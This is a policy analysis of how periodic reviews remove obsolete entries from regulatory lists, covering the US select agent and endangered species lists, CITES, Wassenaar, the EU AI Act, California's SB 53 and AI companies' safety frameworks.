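Deleting an entry takes a two-thirds vote at CITES and the agreement of 42 governments at Wassenaar. In the United States, a federal agency can delete an entry from the lists of dangerous pathogens and endangered species by issuing a regulation. One law requires a review of the list of dangerous pathogens and toxins every two years, and another requires a review of each endangered species every five years. The pathogen list is about a fifth shorter than it was in 2008, although its reviews finish years late. Reviews of endangered species almost always end with no change.

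### The select agent list

The US government calls the pathogens and toxins on its list "select agents". Laboratories that hold them must keep detailed inventories and have their staff vetted. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew up the first list in 1996 with 46 entries, according to *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025). A 2002 law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture to review and republish the list at least every two years. CDC does this for HHS, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) does it for Agriculture. The two agencies share responsibility for "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium.

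The latest HHS rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2024), sets out what the department must consider for each entry:

- how exposure affects human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether effective treatments and vaccines are available;
- anything else the department considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

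APHIS applies similar criteria to animals, plants and farm products. In 2018 Congress added another criterion, which is whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. Neither CITES nor Wassenaar has a criterion for weighing the harm caused by an entry in this way.

Government experts from many agencies advise on the review and the public can comment, but the departments decide. CDC evaluates every agent and toxin on its list each time, while the CITES committees select only a few species. A complete review is much easier for CDC because its list has never had more than about 80 entries.

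### What the reviews removed

The 2012 review was the third, according to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012). The list had grown to 79 entries by 2008, so the early years of review did not shorten it. The table covers the reviews since then.

| Final rule | Added | Removed | Time since the previous rule in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
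| October 2012 | At least 3 | About 16 | – |
| January 2017 | 0 | 0 | 4 years 3 months |
| December 2024 | 0 | 5 | 7 years 11 months |

If these were the third, fourth and fifth reviews, the departments completed five in 22 years. A two-year schedule would have produced eleven.

The 2012 figure for removals is an estimate. The list fell from 79 entries to 66 even though CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added three viruses, including the one that causes SARS. That implies about 16 removals, though the departments may have merged some entries instead of removing them. They also narrowed others. For example, CDC kept monkeypox virus on the list but exempted its West African variant.

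The 2012 review made the largest reduction in the list. It followed a 2010 executive order in which the president told the departments to improve the programme, partly by shortening the list. The order also led them to create a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. They judged the agents on 20 criteria and put 13 in Tier 1. Because the departments were acting on a president's instruction, the 2012 review is weaker evidence of what a routine review achieves.

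The next review removed no agents. In February 2015 CDC (2015) asked whether to drop six: the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, the weakened Pasteur strain of anthrax, and three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and sometimes people. Two years later HHS (2017) decided not to finalise the changes to the list "at this time", although the same rule finalised new provisions on laboratory safety.

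In March 2020 the departments asked about the same six agents again and at least three others. This time they removed the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks crops. The other four candidates were still on the list in March 2025: the Pasteur strain, the Q fever and typhus bacteria, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus.

By then the list had 63 entries, so the review had removed about 7% of it. The departments had formally proposed five removals and one downgrade from Tier 1, and they adopted all but the downgrade, or 83% of the proposals. In 2017, the same departments had adopted none of their proposals under the same law. The five agents removed in 2024 included half of those the departments had declined to remove in 2017.

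### Why some agents stayed

The case for removing *Brucella* was strong. Brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics can treat it. Of the 335 comments that CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the three species and two supported keeping them. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) adds that the listing had effectively prohibited vaccine trials that relied on natural transmission. Few couriers would carry samples, and the high cost of shipping discouraged laboratories from sharing them.

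African horse sickness is a harder case because the virus is often deadly to horses. One commenter opposed its removal because the insects that carry it live in the United States and no vaccine was available there. APHIS answered that the law concerns whether someone would be likely to use an agent for bioterrorism. The virus is a poor weapon because it spreads only where those insects are present, and other countries have vaccines. An entry on this list can therefore become obsolete even if the disease is no less dangerous than before.

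The proposed downgrade concerned the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin. CDC agreed that they did not meet the Tier 1 standard, and nine of the 14 comments supported the change. But the toxin would have stayed in Tier 1, so laboratories that grow the bacteria would have had to work out which rules applied at each stage of an experiment, and inspectors would have found it harder to check those laboratories. CDC therefore kept the bacteria in Tier 1. CITES keeps look-alike species on Appendix II for a similar reason.

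Public comments did not determine the outcome. Nine of ten commenters opposed moving Nipah virus up to Tier 1, but CDC moved it, citing its high death rate and its ability to spread between people.

Wells and colleagues call the system a "regulatory one-way street" because the government has published no clear steps for removing an agent from the list or from Tier 1. The description is fair for Tier 1, whose membership has changed only twice, both times through additions, but less so for the whole list, which has lost a net 16 entries since 2008. Wells and colleagues also argue that strict rules could keep obsolete entries in place by discouraging laboratories from studying an agent, which slows or prevents the research that might justify removing it. APHIS reports that research on Valley fever increased after the departments removed the fungus that causes it from the list in 2012, which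 is consistent with this argument.

### Where ten years went

*Brucella* left the list on 16 January 2025, almost ten years after CDC first asked about removing it. The second attempt alone took 58 months:

1. March 2020: the departments asked for comments.
2. June to December 2020: CDC's expert committee met seven times to consider them.
3. January 2024: the departments published a proposed rule.
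4. December 2024: they published the final rule.
5. January 2025: the removals took effect.

More than three years passed between the committee's last meeting and the proposed rule. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, since CDC had more urgent work. Even so, the department responded to a new danger during that time. In November 2021 it added viruses made by combining parts of the original SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19, and it published the final rule explaining the addition in March 2023. Almost no one opposed the *Brucella* removals, but no one treated them as urgent.

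The departments may also have delayed the list changes by putting too much in one proposal. The 2024 proposal combined them with new requirements for laboratory waste systems, record-keeping and the reporting of discovered agents. Many commenters on the APHIS version objected to these requirements. The departments then separated out the list changes so that they could go ahead, and left the other requirements for a later rule.

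The two-year deadline is loose in practice. APHIS wrote that it had "initiated" the latest review within two years of completing the previous one. If the deadline applies to the start of a review, the interval is two years plus the length of the review, which has recently been about seven years. On that reading, the departments only had to begin the next review by December 2026.

### Five-year reviews of endangered species

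The list under the Endangered Species Act of 1973 is separate from CITES and classifies species as endangered (in danger of extinction) or threatened (likely to become endangered). The Fish and Wildlife Service is responsible for most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, also called NOAA Fisheries, for most marine ones. Section 4(c)(2), described in NOAA Fisheries' *Endangered Species Act 5-Year Reviews*, requires the responsible agency to review every listed species at least once every five years and then determine whether it should leave the list or change category.

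For many years the Fish and Wildlife Service barely carried out this duty. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Reporting and Recovery Planning and Implementation for Endangered Species* (2003) found that until recently the Service had relied on its biennial report to Congress to meet the requirement. The report for 1995 and 1996 reached Congress in 1999. The auditors also found that 34% of listed species had never had a population survey, and that biologists in one office gave three different answers when asked how to classify a very small but stable population.

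The number of reviews that finish on time today is harder to determine. The Service's 2027 budget request (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026) sets targets for new listings and for rules that remove or downgrade species, but none for completing five-year reviews. The two agencies need to complete about 334 reviews a year to cover all 1,669 listed species every five years. In September 2025 the Service opened reviews of 122 species in Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington with a single notice.

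People also sue over missed deadlines. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that has negotiated agreements with the Service over delayed decisions, summarised an official count of 141 such lawsuits covering 1,441 species. Most were about petitions to add or remove species, but some were about late five-year reviews.

### What the reviews recommend

Almost all five-year reviews recommend no change, according to *A new metric for conducting 5‐year reviews to evaluate recovery progress*, a 2024 paper. No official count gives the share that recommend removal or downgrade. An earlier paper, *A simple, sufficient, and consistent method to score the status of threats*, examined 52 species, 27 of which had a recommendation for removal or downgrade. But the researchers chose species to compare different outcomes, so these figures don't show how often reviews recommend either change.

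Their sample is more useful for checking whether favourable recommendations matched the evidence. The researchers scored changes in each species' population and in the threats to it. Of the 27 species, 23 had improved on at least one measure without worsening on the other, and none had worsened on both. Recommendations for looser protection therefore usually seem to have a basis in the evidence.

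Many of the "no change" results are probably correct too. For *Tracking species recovery status to improve U.S. endangered species act decisions* (2024), Davis, Molano-Flores and colleagues asked 75 biologists to score 50 listed species using each species' latest review. On average the species were in poor condition, and about 38% had no known path to recovery. A species in that state still meets the criteria for listing, so it would stay on the list even after a perfect review.

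Other reviews recommend no change without enough information to tell whether one is needed. Nine participants scored the Winkler cactus, which has been on the list since 1998, and 58% of their scores for past and future changes were "unknown". Davis and colleagues found that the reviews varied greatly in detail, perhaps because reviewers had no checklist or questionnaire to follow. The standard scoring system they tested would add little work, since most of the Service's reviewers who timed themselves needed an hour or less per species. In 2024, the Service was still considering whether to use it.

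### From recommendation to rule

A recommendation has no legal effect on a species' listing. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Downlisting and Delisting Workplan* explains that only a separate rulemaking, with public comment and scientific peer review, can change the listing. The Service may revise or withdraw a proposed rule if new information arrives. Its workplan schedules action on these recommendations over about three years, so even an accepted recommendation can wait some time before rulemaking starts.

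These documents don't give the share of recommendations that become rules, or the usual time between a recommendation and its rule. Davis and colleagues count just over 70 species removed in the first fifty years of the Act because they had recovered. Another 11 had been removed as extinct before 2021. That year the Service proposed removing 23 more extinct species. It removed 21 of them in 2023, so the rulemaking took about two years even for extinct species.

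*The Endangered Species Act at 50* (2023), an advocacy report from the Western Caucus Foundation, argues that more than half of 62 official recoveries were really corrections of errors in the original listing. If so, the Act has saved fewer species than the government says. The distinction matters less as evidence about scheduled review, because removing an entry that never belonged on the list is a success whatever the official reason.

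The Service has also struggled to define when a species is ready to come off the list. In 2006 GAO reported that recovery plans generally had no criteria for this. GAO's 2008 testimony, *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service*, adds that only two of eight species had met all their recovery criteria when the Service first proposed removing them. The Service doesn't have to follow its plans, so the other six removals were not necessarily mistaken. It had recently ordered that all new and revised plans include criteria tied to the threats listed in the Act. Eighteen years later it was still revising plans to give each one a measurable definition of recovery.

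Additions to this list are also slow. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration for Endangered Species Act protection?* (2026) reports that the Service often takes a decade or more to complete listings, although the legal limit is two years. So reluctance to remove species cannot explain all the delays. A shortage of staff and money would slow both additions and removals.

### The push for removals in 2025 and 2026

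The Trump administration has made removing species from the list a priority. *The Trump Administration Dismisses the Endangered Species List as ‘Hotel California’* (Inside Climate News) reports that the administration compared the list to the hotel in the Eagles' song, which guests can never leave. In June 2026 Nesvik, the Service's director, told the Senate that recovering and removing species was a major goal (*President’s FY 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

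The budget request to Congress would raise the fund for removals and downgrades from $4.4 million to $7 million and roughly halve spending on new listings. With this money the Service expects to complete five listing packages and to propose or finalise 15 rules that remove or downgrade species. If each rule covered one species, the 15 rules would affect about 0.9% of the list, or one species for every 22 reviews due that year. The number of completed changes would be lower, because the 15 rules include proposals as well as final rules.

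Staffing has changed less steadily. Full-time positions in the Service's general recovery programme fell from 516 in 2025 to 469 in 2026, and the proposed 2027 budget would raise them to 573. The proposal would also give the Service the authority to take over the marine agency's endangered species work. Congress can change or refuse both requests.

More money for removals could clear some obsolete entries, but it could also influence which ones the Service chooses to remove. A separate fund of almost $20 million would go to recovery projects with the greatest potential to get species removed or downgraded, with extra weight for those that most reduce the regulatory burden. An obsolete entry for an obscure plant would probably rank low if the listing obstructed nobody.

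### One decision or two

The select agent law requires the departments to republish the list, so the final rule completes both the review and the decision on whether to change the list. Anyone can see when a review is late, and the departments cannot finish one without publishing a decision on the removals they have proposed. They can still decide against those removals, as HHS did in 2017.

The Fish and Wildlife Service can complete a review before issuing a rule to carry out its recommendation. This lets an agency review hundreds of species without writing hundreds of regulations, and keeps one disputed species from holding up the others. A single package works better for 68 pathogens and toxins than it would for 1,669 species, though the departments still had to split theirs.

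A recommendation can go out of date while it waits for action. The Service's workplan reports substantial new information about several species whose reviews had already recommended removal or downgrade. The Service plans to review the status of those species again before it begins any rulemaking. If the new reviews reach the same conclusion, it will add the species to the workplan, where they will wait for a proposed rule.

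## Review clauses in existing AI rules

The European Union's AI Act requires a yearly assessment of two of its lists, and California law requires yearly advice on whether its definitions need updating. The first European assessment identified a gap that lawmakers have since filled, but it removed nothing. AI companies have added and removed entries faster on their own lists of dangerous capabilities. In 2025, for example, OpenAI stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade people.

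### How the EU can change its lists

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and border control. Systems built for those uses must meet strict requirements before anyone sells them. Both lists cover uses of AI and contain no capability entries, which would name what a system can do whatever its maker intended, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

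Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending. The Commission must consider changes to the eight areas that group the high-risk uses only every four years, starting by August 2028.

The Commission can add, modify or delete a use in Annex III by a "delegated act". This is a rule that the Commission adopts itself and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months. Neither has to vote in favour, so on paper Annex III is much easier to shorten than the CITES or Wassenaar lists. The prohibitions in Article 5 are harder to change because changing them requires new legislation.

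The Commission's power to amend Annex III runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. The yearly assessments continue for as long as the Commission has this power. As with the EU's dual-use list, the expiry date applies to the power to amend the list, not to its entries.

Article 7(3) sets two conditions for deleting a use from Annex III, and the Commission must show that both hold:

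1. the use no longer poses a high risk of harm;
2. deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection for health, safety or fundamental rights under EU law.

An entry that meets the first condition could stay on the list because of the second. Suppose that software for screening job applicants became reliable enough to stop posing a high risk. The Commission would still have to show that removing the entry would not reduce people's overall protection, perhaps because discrimination law already covered the remaining danger. If no other law covered that danger, the entry could remain even though it was obsolete by the ordinary test of risk.

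A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. An obsolete entry could therefore make it easier to add new uses, because they would only have to match a risk that had faded. The Commission has some discretion in weighing the criteria, so it could avoid this, but removing the old entry would be safer.

### The first yearly assessment

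The Commission sent its first assessment to Parliament and the Council in May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. By then much of the evidence was about a year old, because officials had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and closed a public consultation that July.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) proposes no deletions from either list and no changes to Annex III. The main reason, a sensible one, is that the rules for high-risk uses did not apply yet and the Commission had not published its guidelines on which systems they cover. Most national officials also thought it was too early to amend the lists. An assessment at that stage could find dangers the lists had missed, but it could provide little evidence of whether the existing entries worked.

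The method was also better at finding missing entries than obsolete ones. The Commission set two conditions for reviewing the prohibitions: a harmful practice that Article 5 does not cover, and a gap that other EU laws leave open. Both are reasons to add a prohibition, and there is no equivalent test for whether an existing one has become unnecessary.

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. They came from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database that collects mostly press reports of harm from AI. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30%, or some 1,100, deserved a closer look. Of those, roughly two-thirds concerned prohibited or similarly abusive practices, and the rest concerned the areas in Annex III.

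A search like this finds harm, so it mainly shows what the lists are missing. To look for obsolete entries, officials could have identified the listed uses with no recorded incidents, but the Commission published no such list. The results would have needed careful interpretation, since the press may ignore a harmful use and the database is incomplete, but they would have given the next review a starting point. CITES did something similar when it searched its trade records for species that nobody had traded.

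The consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions. Around 20% suggested adding high-risk uses, widening existing ones or creating new areas. The Commission counted anyone who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the list. It reported that most respondents did not support removing any use from Annex III, but it did not say how many did or which uses they wanted removed.

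Several candidates for addition went onto a monitoring list, including AI companions, mental health support chatbots, and debt collection systems. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. This suggestion came closest to defining an entry by capability, although it still depended on the system's intended purpose. The Commission thought existing laws covered the risk well enough and flagged the idea for further monitoring.

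The assessment found one clear gap in Article 5, which bans systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour or exploit their vulnerabilities. The Commission concluded that neither ban covered systems that generate sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented, since these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Lawmakers closed that gap within weeks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to Article 5, one for each kind of material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, just over six months after the Commission delivered its assessment.

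The yearly review was only part of the reason for the new prohibitions. The regulation's preamble cites both the duty to keep Article 5 under review and the widespread use of "nudification" apps. Lawmakers were already negotiating the regulation when the assessment arrived, and Parliament adopted its position less than four weeks later. They would probably have added the prohibitions without the review.

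The same regulation also loosened some rules. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by those laws can count as high-risk. Lawmakers moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. This is closer to a transfer than a removal, because the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. Both changes came from ordinary legislation, because the yearly review does not cover Annex I.

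Lawmakers postponed the requirements for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but they kept all its entries and did not change the rules for reviewing and deleting them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. The delay gives companies temporary relief from every entry, obsolete or not, but does not shorten the list.

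The delay also weakens the next reviews, because the Commission said it needed practical experience to judge how the high-risk rules work, and it will have none before December 2027. Its second yearly assessment was due in 2026 and a third should follow in 2027, so the first three will all rely mostly on predictions about Annex III.

### The EU's training-compute threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which brings the model under extra rules for systemic risk. The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, much as the Wassenaar list used theoretical operations per second as a proxy for a computer's military value.

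Springlex's *Article 51*, a copy of the provision, says that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act in light of technological developments. It sets no date for this, and the yearly assessment covers only the prohibitions and Annex III. The threshold therefore has no yearly review, although it is perhaps the figure in the Act most likely to become outdated.

France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. By February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU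 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which might have made the Act less dependent on a single number, had lower priority.

Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The July amendments did not change Article 51.

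It isn't clear that the Commission should simply raise the threshold. As companies train larger models, a fixed threshold catches more of them, including some that are no longer unusual. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a higher threshold could exempt models as capable as those the original one caught. American auditors similarly criticised increases in the computer limit for neglecting what the machines could do.

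### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

The California Department of Technology must assess whether these definitions, which cover the models and both groups of developers, still fit, and recommend any changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it must repeat the review every year after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the department must consider federal and international standards and feedback from interested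 parties, among other factors.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the clause as a guard against "scope creep". Without updates, cheaper computing could bring smaller developers under a law meant for the best-funded companies. The computing and revenue thresholds partly limit each other. A small company that trains a model above the computing threshold becomes a frontier developer, but it avoids the heavier duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

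The Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and legislators would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. The five-year reviews of endangered species also change nothing until somebody acts on a finding, but the Fish and Wildlife Service can write the rule itself.

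SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change. They can drop a capability from the framework, but they must publicly explain why.

### Company safety frameworks

These frameworks are the closest thing to existing lists of capability entries. A company names the capabilities that could cause severe harm, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Three of the leading developers revised their lists repeatedly between 2023 and 2025:

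| Company and date of revision | Main additions | Main removals or downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Automating AI research | Autonomous replication as a separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment | Autonomous self-replication |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological threats and some kinds of autonomy moved to a lower tier |
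| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | None |

Deceptive alignment means a model appears to share its developers' goals while working against them. Autonomous replication means a model can acquire money and computers and run copies of itself without help.

The lists usually cover three to five areas of risk, so removing one can cut a fifth or more of the list. A company can remove an area as soon as its managers agree. No treaty body or regulator in the earlier cases has revised its list this freely, and the frameworks have not had the CITES problem of keeping entries that everyone agrees are obsolete.

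But several of these removals were really rewrites. Anthropic replaced a threshold for replication with one for automating AI research, which it evidently considered a better measure of dangerous autonomy. OpenAI split up its "model autonomy" category, making self-improvement a tracked category and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a lower tier of "research categories", for risks it wanted to study but that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Nuclear and radiological threats went into the same tier. Moving a risk to this tier is like moving a species from Appendix I to Appendix II, because the company still watches the risk, but under looser rules.

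### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework altogether. The first version, in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. It could therefore have held back a model solely because it was too effective at changing people's beliefs.

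The April 2025 version introduced five criteria for a tracked category. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that AI made it substantially worse than before. It also had to be instantaneous or irremediable, so that waiting for harm to appear would be too late. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

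OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The reasoning is coherent, because propaganda usually works gradually and a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for campaigns and close accounts. An outside safety researcher told *Fortune* that handling persuasion through the terms of service seemed reasonable. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments.

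OpenAI removed the persuasion entry in the same revision that introduced new listing criteria. It had not found that persuasion failed the old criteria. The danger also remained, since OpenAI had recently rated several of its own models, including GPT-4o and o1, medium for persuasion. The entry was therefore not obsolete in the usual sense. At CITES, governments set the listing criteria separately from decisions on most species, which makes it easier to tell whether the species or the criteria have changed.

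OpenAI was also regulating itself, and a company that removes a category avoids the cost of testing for it and the risk of having to delay a product. That gives outsiders a reason to want the evidence, even if the decision was right. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Two well-informed companies therefore disagreed about whether much the same capability belonged on the list.

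The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This resembles Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion, but OpenAI can act without anyone else's agreement.

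### A draft treaty with a lower threshold

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and have a technical body keep such limits up to date.

The most predictable change to a cap of this kind is a reduction. If better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, the cap would have to be halved to keep the same models out of reach. Governments raised the Wassenaar computer limit, by contrast, because they wanted to stop controlling machines that had become ordinary. The draft aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it is safe, so a model would not become acceptable merely because many developers could build it.

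A technical body could use measurements of algorithmic progress to calculate how far to lower the cap. Raising it, however, would depend on whether researchers had learned to control more capable systems, which cannot be determined by counting operations. Governments would probably want to make that safety judgement themselves.

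## Why some reviews remove entries and others do not

It is too early to tell whether reviews of the AI rules will ever remove much. The table below compares the older lists with the part of the EU's AI Act that the Commission can amend itself.

| | CITES Ten-Year Review | CITES Periodic Review | Wassenaar | US pathogen list | US endangered species | EU AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
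| Interval | One review, 1981–1994 | 4–6 years | 1 year | 2 years in law, 4–8 in practice | 5 years | 1 year |
| Who picks the entries | Swiss chairman, from trade records | Scientific committees | Member governments | No selection, covers all | No selection, covers all | No selection, covers all |
| Who pays | Volunteers and donors | Volunteer governments and donors | Each member, for its own experts | US government | US government | European Commission |
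| Who must propose the change | Any party, usually Switzerland | A range State, or Switzerland if none will | A member government | The two departments | The responsible agency | The Commission |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote | Consensus of 42 states | Agency regulation | Agency regulation | Commission act, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| If nobody acts | Entry stays | Entry stays | Entry stays, unless it has an expiry clause | Entry stays | Entry stays | Entry stays |
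| Removals | 33 in 1987, few later | 43 species, 20 of them without a finished review | 22 paragraphs at five plenaries | About 21 since 2008 | Just over 70 recovered species in 50 years | None |
| Time taken | 6 years to the first deletions | 2–14 years from selection to vote | 14–47 months from proposal to national law | Nearly 5 years for the latest removals | About 2 years for a rule on extinct species | No removal yet |

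The removal figures measure different things. Some of the Wassenaar paragraphs were replaced by controls on know-how, and some of the endangered species might have come off the list without a five-year review. But the gaps between the figures are too large for these differences to explain. The roughly 21 pathogens removed equal about a quarter of the 2008 list, while the 43 species are about 0.1% of the CITES appendices.

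Two rows of the table, the default outcome and the review interval, explain little of the difference in removals. On almost every list, an entry stays by default, which may keep all the counts low but can't explain why they differ. Shorter review intervals don't go with more removals either. The pathogen list, whose reviews finish years late, has shrunk by a larger share than the Wassenaar list, which members revise every year.

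### Someone has to want the removal

An entry is removed only when somebody wants it gone enough to do the work. At Wassenaar this is often a company losing sales to foreign competitors. In the Periodic Review it is usually a range State with staff to spare. When no range State came forward, as happened with most of the cats, the listing stayed. The motive need not be commercial. Australia had no exports at stake when it sought to remove extinct mammals such as the thylacine, and it succeeded within two years.

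Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, write that campaign groups sometimes draft CITES proposals and then look for a government to submit them. They add that iconic species tend to attract support for trade restrictions. Extinct grebes do not attract this kind of support.

The pathogen list counts against this explanation. Nearly everyone who commented on *Brucella* wanted at least one species removed, but the removal still took almost ten years.

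At the 2025 CITES conference, governments adopted four of the nine proposals to delete or downgrade species, judging by the results in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The four covered the bontebok, two seals and a conifer. Proposals for giraffes, a black rhinoceros, the peregrine falcon and two African timber trees failed, although all five had determined sponsors. Gabon wanted to delete the central African populations of one of the trees, the African padauk. Congo, Cameroon and the Central African Republic backed it, but the EU, Kenya, Britain and the United States opposed it, and the proposal lost by 51 votes to 57.

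The giraffe proposal would have removed the populations of eight southern African countries from the appendices. WWF agreed that these populations were generally well managed and stable or increasing, but withheld support because the listing criteria advise against listing some populations of a species and not others. Senegal, Niger and others worried about enforcement.

Commercial interest also works differently in the two systems. A company's complaint can start a removal in export control, while at CITES an obvious wish to trade can make other governments wary. *CITES CoP20*, which Jones wrote for the wildlife charity Born Free, welcomed the defeat of the giraffe and falcon proposals as evidence that the treaty could resist "pressures from trade interests".

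Removals need funding as well as support. The CITES conference approved about $6.6 million for the Secretariat's entire work programme in 2026. The US Fish and Wildlife Service asked for $7 million for removals and downgrades alone, on a list about a twenty-fifth of the size. A CITES review cannot begin without funding, though the Service's slow record suggests that funding alone is not enough.

### A simple test for obsolescence

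Two tests let officials look up a fact instead of making a hard judgement about danger. With the "never traded" test, one Swiss official drew up 61 proposals from trade records and a questionnaire, and governments adopted more than half of them at the first attempt. The foreign availability test worked similarly at Wassenaar, where members removed a chip-making machine from the list seven months after American officials found equivalents on sale in China.

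A test of this kind would still produce many candidates for removal. Morton and co-authors tracked wild-caught mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians in CITES trade from 2000 to 2018. Over a thousand species appeared in commercial trade, but most were unlikely to reappear in the recent records. Some may have dropped out because buyers lost interest, others because the controls worked or the animals became scarce, so a reviewer would have to investigate further before deleting any.

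Extinct animals are the best evidence against this explanation. No test is much simpler than whether an animal still exists, yet the Caribbean monk seal was not voted on until fourteen years after it was selected for review. Six extinct Australian mammals selected at the same meeting were removed from the list in two years.

A simple test therefore seems to help with finding obsolete entries and writing up the case for removing them. It helps most when one person or office can work through a long list, as the Swiss chairman did, and much less when everyone already knows an entry is obsolete.

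### Reviewers who cannot decide

In several of these systems, one body reviews an entry and another decides what to do about it. The second body could fail to act on a recommendation, and on the US endangered species list some recommendations go out of date before the Fish and Wildlife Service acts on them.

CITES fits this explanation badly. The conference adopted 87% of the changes from the Periodic Review that reached a recorded vote, or 75% if the five reviews that the Animals Committee stopped in 2012 count as failures. Far more reviews failed before producing a recommendation, with 43 of the 133 animal selections ending because nobody volunteered or paid for the work.

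The pathogen list is also evidence against this explanation. The same departments review the list and decide on changes in a single regulation, yet in 2017 they adopted none of the removals they had considered. Combining the two steps did force them to announce that outcome publicly.

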